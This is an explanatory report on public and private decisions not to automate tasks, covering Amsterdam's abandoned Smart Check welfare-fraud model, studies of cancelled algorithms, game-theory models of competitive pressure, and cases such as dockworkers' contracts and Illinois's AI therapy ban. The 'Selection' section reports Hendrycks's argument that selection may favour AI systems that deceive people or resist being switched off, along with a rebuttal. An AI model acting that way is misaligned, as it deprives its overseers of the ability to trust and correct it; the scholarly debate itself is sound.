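The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The date for Article 49 is less certain than the others. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49 is in section 5, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may formally stand. But it would have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in section 1, which is postponed.

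Public authorities may have even longer to comply. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare office that installs a fraud model in the summer of 2027 could use it for three years before the high-risk rules apply.

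### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check system passed extensive assessment before it was stopped. City officials began designing it in 2019 and hoped it would eventually replace the caseworkers who choose which benefit applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators could demand an applicant's bank records or visit their home unannounced, and the payment might be late.

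The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model combined its 15 data points into a risk score and flagged anyone above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

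Before testing for bias, the city had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures, using results from the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

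The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

This choice involved a trade-off. The share of applicants wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong, which for Dutch applicants is 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.7%. If the model still flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, it could match that 13.7% only if about 26% of those flags were wrong. Compared with flags for non-Dutch applicants, flags for Dutch applicants would then be even less reliable than before. Lighthouse Reports points out that such trade-offs are unavoidable when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation.

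When the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few authorities do, and found that caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

The developers then changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged both groups about equally often, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. However, the disadvantage for full-time parents grew, and the city had not checked whether applicants had children.

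### The objections and the pilot

The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After its criticism, they reduced the number of variables and removed age, but the council still wanted them to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that checking everyone by algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

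Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought that no technical change could rescue the project. He argued that reweighting might help migrants on average and still leave migrant women worse off, and he questioned whether a city may use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. Neither he nor the Participation Council could veto the pilot. Elected city councillors could have debated it, but officials told them about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

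The pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications and failed on all of the city's main goals:

- It mostly led to more investigations, not fewer.
- It was barely more or less likely than the old process to pick applications that deserved investigation.
- It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, so its bias had reversed since the first tests.

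Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the threshold of 0.56 too low. The model was trained on cases where more than half needed investigation, so it flagged too many people in a population where few did. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but it would still have had to explain why the bias had reversed.

Some of that bias may have been chance, because there were so few applications. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 women and 12.3% of 800 men, which is also a 22% difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. In effect, the city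 required evidence that the model did not discriminate, and stopped using it because the evidence was inconclusive.

### Who said no, and to what

De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. At the end of November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that political pressure was mounting before officials ended the project.

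The city decided not to automate because it had tested the model on real applications against goals set in advance, and because a politician had to defend the results in public. Its formal assessments had not stopped it. It had completed a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, IAMA and an ethical guide, and still went ahead. The city's reason for stopping was Groot Wassink's objection to the bias, which a better model might not have. The Participation Council had made a broader objection, to the practice itself.

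Officials have since made the refusal sound both temporary and permanent. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, told the reporters that it was perhaps not yet time to use AI for this purpose. He also said of evaluating applicants with AI, "Niente, zero, nada. We’re not going to do that anymore." An official who inherits the decision could read it either way.

The caseworkers took over again, although the city had measured their biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this difficult to accept because returning to a biased process was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare work but had postponed it several times by June 2025. His criticism seems fair, because the city's good grounds for rejecting the model also gave it a reason to correct its caseworkers' biases.

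The entry in the Algorithm Register records very little of this. It gives the status as "out of use" and the end date as September 2023, two months before Groot Wassink announced the decision. It still lists the advantages the city expected, including that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also includes the city's promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents. It omits the pilot's results and the reason for stopping, so an official in another city who found the entry would see a promising model without any warning. The city had time to add this information, since the entry was last changed on 10 September 2025, nearly two years after the announcement.

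### Who forces an end, and why

Researchers who study abandoned systems have had to reconstruct such decisions from news reports, court papers and interviews. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study from Cardiff's Data Justice Lab, found 61 systems that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Authorities had stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and only three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that appeared to come before any use.

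| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The authority doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The authority's own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The numbers add up to more than 61 because several factors often combined, as in Amsterdam. The most common factor, doubt about whether the system worked, supports only a temporary refusal. Most of the legal challenges came from people whom a system had harmed or from groups such as unions and civil liberties organisations, often after years of damage. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly demanded repayments from benefit recipients, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews and press coverage. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did better by inviting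 outside researchers to evaluate a predictive policing system during its trial and using their findings when it decided against the system.

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, traced 40 campaigns against algorithms in public services and private companies. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly by choice but usually after outside criticism. Few publicly explained why. Oregon's human services department dropped a child welfare tool two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. Courts also forced owners to abandon some systems, but these cases took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

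They found that some owners who announced an algorithm before deploying it gave it up before it harmed anyone, so early notice can help an office that may want to refuse. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other procedures depended on. When courts struck down systems that allocated care, officials had to train human assessors quickly. Products sometimes remained in use elsewhere after one owner abandoned them. Palo Alto dropped the predictive policing software PredPol, but the company still had contracts with dozens of other American cities.

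Both studies probably overstate the role of campaigns. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct, and Redden and colleagues relied on what experts and the press already knew. By contrast, the Dutch audit, which got its answers directly from organisations, found that 121 of the 141 ended systems were experiments that had never gone into regular use. The reasons organisations gave included weak predictions, negative advice from the legal department and a lack of staff.

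The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the audit's English summary, adds that 82 of the 141 had performed as well as the organisations expected or better, so poor performance alone does not explain why they ended. A ministry that drops a working experiment because its programmer has left has not decided that people should do the task, and it may restart the experiment as soon as it hires another programmer. Yet the register could list both that experiment and Smart Check as "out of use".

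### What a record of refusals would contain

An authority could fix much of this by adding a short record whenever it rejects or ends a system. Redden and colleagues suggest asking of any cancelled system at what stage it ended, how long it ran after people raised concerns, and what it took to stop it. A record of a decision not to automate also needs the grounds, the human alternative and a reopening condition. For Smart Check it might look like this:

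| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Task that stays with people | Choosing which benefit applications to investigate |
| Who decided, and when | Rutger Groot Wassink, November 2023 |
| Stage reached | Live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications |
| Grounds, each marked "in principle" or "for now" | For now: more investigations, no clear gain in accuracy, and bias against women and Dutch nationals |
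| How well people do the task | More than half of investigations find no wrongdoing, and caseworkers also wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often |
| Objections | The Participation Council asked the city to stop in March 2022, 20 months before it did |
| Software staff may still use | For example, address checks, but no risk scores |
| Who enforces this | A named manager, who reviews new software purchases |
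| Past cases | Whether the city rechecked applications that the model had flagged |
| Reopening condition | For example, an outside test in which a new model wrongly flags fewer people in every group than caseworkers do |

The last four entries are the hardest to fill in, because the city must decide things it could otherwise leave vague. If the city had accepted the Participation Council's objection, it would have marked the grounds "in principle", and a better test result would not be enough to reopen the question.

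Such records would take staff time, and some Dutch organisations already complain that their developers spend too much of it on accountability paperwork. Requiring a record for every idea raised in a meeting would be excessive. It would be more practical to require one at a formal event, such as a purchase request, a budget application or the start of a pilot, and this would also cover proposals that an office rejects before anyone builds anything. The records would also help other authorities. Redden and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing an automated system publicly explain how they have dealt with earlier failures of similar systems, which they can do only if the offices that stopped those systems have published their reasons.

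## Why would competition undo a decision not to automate?

A published record may stop a company from forgetting why it kept a task with people, but it doesn't protect the company from a rival that automates the task and charges less. If customers switch to the rival, the company may have to automate the task too or lose part of its business. An example with invented numbers shows how this pressure works and makes the published arguments easier to compare.

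### Two lenders and one task

Two lenders compete for the same borrowers. At each, a loan officer decides every application, and each lender earns 10 a year. If only one lets an AI system decide, it saves on salaries, lowers its rates and attracts the other's borrowers, so it earns 13 and the other earns 6. If both automate, they match each other's lower rates, neither gains borrowers, and each earns 8.

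| | B keeps its loan officers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its loan officers** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A automates** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Lender A earns more by automating, whether or not Lender B does. If B keeps its loan officers, A earns 13 instead of 10, and if B automates, A earns 8 instead of 6. B is in the same position, so both automate and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The lenders could promise each other to keep their loan officers, but each would still earn more by breaking the promise.

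A lender's reasons for wanting human decisions do not change these numbers, but they may change how it responds to them. A lender that refused to automate for now, because the model was biased, will probably reconsider when it sees its rival earning 13. One that refused on principle might accept earning 6 for as long as it can pay its staff.

### What could hold both lenders back

The lenders compete every year, so each can respond to what the other did. Suppose each keeps its loan officers as long as the other does, but automates permanently once the other has automated. A lender that automates first gains 3 in the first year and then loses 2 in every later year, because it earns 8 instead of 10. If it values each year's earnings at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses are worth 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) today. They equal the gain of 3 when *d* is 0.6 and exceed it when *d* is higher.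 A lender that is close to bankruptcy, or whose managers expect to leave next year, may well have a *d* below 0.6.

A regulator could instead fine any lender that automates. With a penalty of 10 and a probability *p* of detection, a lender that automates alone expects 13 − 10*p*, which is no better than 10 when *p* is at least 0.3. The penalty multiplied by the probability of detection must be at least 3, so a penalty of 5 would require 60% detection, and a penalty of 2 would fail even if the regulator caught every case. Similarly, California's $500 fine alone would not deter an employer that saves more than $500 by skipping a proper review.

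Customers could also pay extra for a human decision. If this premium adds 3 to the earnings of a lender with loan officers, the lender makes 13 when neither lender automates, which is as much as it could make by being the only one to automate. With a premium of 2.5, both lenders would earn 12.5 with loan officers, so one of them automates to earn 13. The other then earns 8.5 by keeping its loan officers and only 8 by automating too, so it keeps them and serves the borrowers who will pay for a human decision.

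All of these remedies require somebody to know whether people are still doing the work. A lender that automated in secret would escape both retaliation and the fine, and would also collect the premium if it kept advertising human decisions.

### When each would hold back if sure of the other

Suppose borrowers dislike automated decisions enough that a lender automating alone would earn only 9 instead of 13, and the other numbers stay the same. Lender A now prefers to keep its loan officers if B does, because it earns 10 rather than 9. But if B automates, A earns 8 by automating too and only 6 by keeping its loan officers. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Whether both lenders keep their loan officers or both automate depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should keep its loan officers if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

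In an assurance game, the lenders don't need a fine, and a public commitment may be enough, because neither wants to break it while the other keeps it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same commitment would do very little. Organisations that call for a joint pledge not to automate something should therefore first ask whether a participant would gain by being the only one to break it.

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons could work without enforcement if each government thinks automating the launch decision would endanger its own country. If either thinks a faster automated response would give it a decisive advantage, it has a reason to sign the statement and automate anyway. It can be hard to find out which of these a government believes.

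### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives an economic reason why competing firms might automate more than is good for them. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces its staff, it keeps all the savings, but every firm in the market shares the loss of what those workers can no longer afford to spend.

Suppose two firms each earn 10, and automating saves a firm 7 but destroys 8 in sales, a loss the two firms share equally. A firm that automates alone earns 10 + 7 − 4 = 13, and its rival earns 10 − 4 = 6. If both automate, each earns 10 + 7 − 8 = 9. Each firm therefore earns more by automating, whatever the other does, but when both automate they earn less than the 10 they started with. A single firm with the whole market would not automate, because it would save 7 and lose 8.

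In the full model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Automating a task saves the firm *s* but reduces market spending by ℓ. With *N* identical firms, each counts only its own share of that loss, ℓ/*N*, and automates (*s* − ℓ/*N*) ÷ *k* of its tasks, where *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. If the firms acted together, they would count the whole loss and automate only (*s* − ℓ) ÷ *k*.

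In one of their illustrations, AI costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in the market concerned. With *k* equal to one wage, *s* is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. The firms would jointly earn most if each automated 35% of its tasks, but competition pushes them further:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks each automates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
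| 2 | 52.5% |
| 7 | 65% |
| Very many | almost 70% |

An agreement among only some of the firms would only partly solve the problem. If four of the seven coordinated, they would each automate 50% while the other three stayed at 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that all seven would agree, because each would gain by cheating, rivals cannot easily observe how a firm organises its work, and a firm that has automated cannot easily go back. Retaliation is also harder with many firms, because one firm's cheating may go unnoticed and the others can punish it only by automating too, which would also hurt them.

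They conclude that a tax on each automated task would fix the problem and that several more popular policies would not. In the example of the two lenders, a 50% tax on profits would turn 10, 13, 6 and 8 into 5, 6.5, 3 and 4, and automating would still pay more in both columns of the table. A basic income paid to everyone might raise all four numbers but would not change the differences between them. A tax of 3 on automating would reduce the lone automator's earnings from 13 to 10 and remove the temptation. Retraining also helps in their model, because displaced workers who find good jobs keep spending.

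Other economists have found reasons why even a firm without competitors might automate too much. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas summarise this work, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue that firms ignore the hardship of displaced workers who cannot borrow while they look for new jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that developers favour "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without making production much more efficient. An agreement between competitors would not help in those cases, because the people harmed are outside the firms.

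The layoff trap rests on strong assumptions. The basic model has one market and one period, and firms' owners spend none of their profits in that market. If owners do spend some there, the gap narrows. In a version where every task is equally easy to automate, it closes if they spend at least ℓ/*s* of their profits there, which is half in the illustration. Money that a bank saves on loan officers also goes to somebody, such as a shareholder or a data-centre builder, and part of it comes back as demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not diagnosed a crisis. They suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs.

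Their mechanism is also more convincing for layoffs across an economy than for a single task. If every lender dismissed its loan officers, the lost salaries would hardly affect borrowers as a group. The bigger threat to a lender that wants to keep its loan officers is losing borrowers to a cheaper rival.

### Foreign rivals and cheaper AI

Now suppose lender B is in another country, where the regulator cannot fine it, and B automates. Lender A still faces a 30% chance of a penalty of 10 if it automates, so it expects to earn 8 − 3 = 5 with automation and 6 without. It keeps its loan officers, but they decide fewer applications because B has taken many of the borrowers. A national rule can thus stop every firm it covers from automating while people decide a shrinking share of the loans.

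Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination, or border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions. A charge of 3 on B's automated loans would be enough here. The charge would be harder to calculate for a service than for a shipment of steel, because customs officers cannot inspect how a foreign lender reached its decisions.

Cheaper AI can undo an arrangement that used to work. The next table covers a hypothetical fall in AI prices that adds 1, and later 2, to the earnings of any lender that automates.

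| | At first | AI somewhat cheaper | AI cheaper still |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender that automates alone earns | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Each earns if both automate | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Weight on the future for retaliation to work | 0.6 | 0.8 | none is enough |
| Detection needed with a penalty of 10 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Premium needed | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the last column, the lenders lose nothing by automating together, so the threat of retaliation does not deter them. Only other people, such as applicants or loan officers, still have a reason to object. A lender could reach this point without anyone changing their mind about human decisions, which is a good reason to include the price of AI among the conditions for reopening a decision not to automate.

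AI that does more work per task can instead produce what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place. Each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but when all do so, the gains cancel out. If lenders earn 10 each when all hold back and 8 each when all automate, an agreement to hold back is worth 2 to each lender. That would stay the same if a lone automator's earnings rose from 13 to 15, but the gain from breaking the agreement would rise from 3 to 5.

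### Selection

So far the lenders have chosen what pays best. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI could displace people even if organisations did not choose this way, because those that resist handing work to AI will lose ground to those that hand it over. Human decisions could become rare even if A never automated. If B automated and both lenders grew in proportion to their earnings, A's share of the business would fall from a half to 32% after one year, 18% after two and 9% after three.

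Hendrycks expects companies to hand over decisions gradually. At first, people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years in which they find little to correct, the company removes them to save money, and later it gives the AI broader goals and more authority. As evidence that competition erodes safety, Hendrycks points out that developers moved from programs with rules that people could inspect to systems that perform better but are much harder to understand.

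Hendrycks then extends the argument from organisations to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and variants that spread at different rates. He argues that AI systems meet all these conditions, and that selection will therefore favour those that spread most successfully, including by deceiving people or making themselves hard to switch off. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, whether or not the system intends anything.

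In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders wanted them to be. People still decide which AI systems to copy and sell, and they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems that copied themselves without human control could become dangerous. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way of producing selfish creatures, in computers as well as in living things.

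This reply is a strong objection to the claim that AI will become selfish, but it does not address the claim about organisations. An obedient AI system can replace a loan officer as well as a selfish system can, and a manager will probably hand over the task sooner if the system can be trusted. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle, and discusses regulation as one way to counter it. Hendrycks's argument therefore describes what happens if nobody intervenes, and the disagreement is largely about how likely effective intervention is.

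### Institutions that no longer need people

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry to whole societies, calling it "gradual disempowerment". They argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape labour law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this idea with older accounts in which AI systems suddenly seize control.

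David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that states which schooled their people and gave them a say in government ended up with stronger armies and richer economies, so competition favoured states that treated their people well. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said. Once AI can produce the goods and fight the wars, competition between states no longer protects people in this way.

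If this is right, the remedies for the two lenders would also weaken over time. Borrowers who have lost their wages can't pay a premium for a human decision, and a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to fine a lender on their behalf.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes the argument. He thinks its convincing versions need either AI systems that do not serve their owners' interests or a small group of people who gain power over everyone else. Otherwise, people would still own the AI systems and could live on the profits, or on taxes that governments collect from them. Defenders reply that this would leave people more exposed than they are now. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives only on dividends or a state payment would depend completely on a government continuing to protect that income.

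Governments look after many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. The treatment of pensioners is weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's work matters, because pensioners vote and most have relatives who work. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies another assumption, that technological progress continues without interruption, and little in recent years has undermined it.

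The argument is more useful for some decisions than for others. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. Replacing them with AI would remove a much larger check on power than replacing a bank's loan officers would. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore care most about keeping people in jobs where they can stop an abuse.

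### Where the pressure is weak or welcome

Competition can also work against automation when the automation is bad. The lenders' table assumes that the model works. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of causing a scandal that costs the lender 12. A lender that automated alone would then expect 13 − 3 = 10, so it would gain nothing by automating. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where strict regulation and passengers' demand for safety made flying much safer in a competitive market. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

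This works best when customers can see the failure. A plane crash makes the news, but a loan applicant whom a model wrongly refuses may never find out that the refusal was a mistake, and the lender may never learn that the applicant would have repaid. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor or an aircraft, and that engineers understand its workings less well, so regulators will find it harder to list what can go wrong. In any case, the threat of failure protects human work only until the system becomes reliable.

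Many tasks are done by organisations that have no competitors. Amsterdam's benefit applicants cannot apply to another city's welfare office instead, so the city could let caseworkers choose investigations again without losing applicants. Courts, registries and licensing authorities are in a similar position. They do face tight budgets, growing backlogs and comparisons with other authorities, which can also push them to automate. But a council that wants to resist this pressure can vote for more money, an option that a lender losing borrowers does not have. Armies, however, do have rivals, and losing to them has the most serious consequences.

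States also restrain markets often enough that nobody should assume they will fail. For example, according to Boudry and Friederich, critics expected competition to erode safety in nuclear power, but safety standards rose for decades. Some analysts now think those standards are excessive, which suggests that governments can restrain a technology even more than is useful. Unlike the lenders, governments can demand payroll and purchasing records that a competitor could never see. Finding out whether they have used such powers to keep tasks with people requires looking at actual cases.

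The spread of automation is not always a failure. If joint automation earned each lender 12 instead of 8, both would automate and be better off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that firms may even automate too little when displaced workers move into better-paid jobs and spend more. Each firm then receives only part of the benefit, so the right policy is a subsidy. They consider this unlikely at present, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting income losses.

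The lenders' table also leaves out the borrowers. Each lender's earnings fell from 10 to 8 because both cut their rates, so borrowers gained part of what the lenders lost. An agreement to keep loan officers could therefore keep loans expensive, and competition authorities might treat it as a cartel. The lenders would need to justify the agreement by a benefit other than their own profits, such as fewer wrongful refusals or a person who can answer for each decision, and they would have to show that this benefit is worth the higher rates to borrowers.

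## What has happened to refusals to automate under pressure?

In the two-lender model, a refusal to automate fails unless something changes what each competitor gains by breaking it. Dockworkers, scriptwriters, a state legislature, city councils and an AI company have all tried to prevent the automation of some task while others had reasons to automate it. Their experiences show what rivals stood to gain, what enforced each refusal and how long it lasted.

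### Dockworkers on the US East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) negotiates for about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas (S&P Global, 2023). Its 2018 contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defined as "devoid of human interaction" (Supply Chain Dive). Before the next contract, the union said it would not accept even semi-automation (The Maritime Executive, *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*). Its members struck for three days in autumn 2024.

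The union got less than it had demanded. According to Fortune (2025), the new contract gives ports more leeway to introduce technology but makes them hire workers when they do, and it keeps full automation off the table. It lasts until 30 September 2030. The text published by USMX, the employers' alliance, treats each task differently:

| Task | Rule until 2030 |
|---|---|
| Running a terminal | No full automation |
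| Lifting containers on and off ships | No remotely operated cranes |
| Stacking containers in the yard | New cranes may be remotely operated, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time |
| Clerical work, such as recording deliveries | No automation or AI |

The staffing rule for yard cranes matters because the ban on full automation is narrow. A terminal where one person watched 20 cranes would not be "devoid of human interaction", so it would not violate the ban, but it would break the staffing rule whenever it served ships and trucks at the same time.

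An employer that wants to introduce other technology must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they disagree, a joint committee tries to settle the matter, and after that an arbitrator decides. The union can therefore delay such technology and bargain over jobs, but it can't block it permanently.

The union can also demand an audit by an outsider both sides choose. An employer that has broken the technology rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, dockworkers may stop work. The penalty is $3.65 million over a full year, about the cost of 36 workers at $100,000 each. A large terminal might save more than that by automating, so the threat of a stoppage is probably the stronger deterrent.

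The ILA contract covers about 35 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, so a port in Georgia can't undercut one in Virginia by automating. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, but those ports can't take over the unloading of containers bound for Atlanta. West Coast ports are a more realistic threat, because shippers can send goods on from there by rail. Under the West Coast contract, quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), the union may not interfere with "labor-saving devices" and accepts that robotic terminals will displace dockworkers. In 2023 the ILA's leader, Harold Daggett, called on dockworkers around the world to fight automation together. If they succeeded, rival ports would face similar limits.

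### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first terms on AI by striking for nearly five months in 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99% of voting members approved the contract. It bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work and from making writers use AI, and it requires them to tell writers when material they give them came from AI.

These terms protect writers' pay and credit more than they reserve writing for people. They do not clearly forbid a studio from generating a draft and hiring someone to rewrite it. But the studio cannot use the draft to reduce that writer's credit, so it saves less by generating one. In terms of the two-lender model, the contract mostly lowers the gain from automating, while the dockworkers' contract adds a penalty.

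The writers' terms survived their first renewal. According to the WGA, the contract for May 2026 to May 2030 keeps every AI protection from 2023 and adds a requirement that companies notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but cannot veto it. WGA (2026) reports that 90.38% of voting members approved the contract a week before the old one ran out.

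The union negotiated from a weak position. Jobs were scarce, and it accepted higher health insurance premiums and out-of-pocket costs for its members. The studios may have left the AI terms alone because the union would have fought for them, or because the studios had little to gain by changing them. If they had little to gain only because they still want human scripts, better AI could make the 2030 negotiation much harder. The contract also doesn't bind people who make videos outside the studio system, who compete for the same audience.

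### Illinois reserves therapy and teaching

A legislature can bind every provider in its territory, whether or not the workers have a union. Illinois did this in August 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law prohibiting AI therapy that legislators had passed unanimously. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), an announcement from the state's professional licensing department, quotes a representative of the state's social workers' association calling the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity".

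The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded session. The professional may not let AI:

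- make therapeutic decisions independently;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- produce treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved.

The first three prohibitions apply however good the AI becomes, because the law sets no test that a better system could pass and no date for reconsidering them. They work as a refusal in principle, although the stated purpose of protecting people from unqualified providers sounds like a concern about performance, and some legislators may have meant only a refusal for now. The fourth prohibition is weaker because a therapist could approve an AI-generated plan without properly reviewing it.

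The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) investigates complaints and, after a hearing, can issue fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that providers such as Ash Therapy blocked users in Illinois until the companies knew what the law required, so the threat of a fine seems to have deterred them.

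But someone who loses access to Ash can still describe their problems to a general chatbot. The law exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy", so a company that never advertises therapy could argue that its chatbot is exempt. The ban may therefore move some users from mental health products to general chatbots. Other states have chosen looser rules. Utah, for example, requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to make disclosures to users, according to HeplerBroom's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*.

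Illinois also passed a law in 2025 requiring a qualified person to teach each community college course. Instructors may use AI to supplement their teaching, but a college may not use it as the sole source of instruction. The law does not specify how much of the teaching the instructor must do, so a college under financial pressure could give one instructor many more students and let software do most of the explaining.

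### Cities and face recognition

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and other cities soon followed. Without the software, detectives have to identify a stranger in a photograph by showing it to witnesses or colleagues. The councils mainly wanted to prevent wrongful arrests and constant surveillance, not to preserve detectives' work.

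Some limits on police use of face recognition did not last. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, as murders rose, its council let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia heavily restricted local police use in 2021 and replaced that restriction with a more permissive law a year later. In both places, the pressure came from crime and from police who wanted the tool, rather than from competitors in the ordinary sense.

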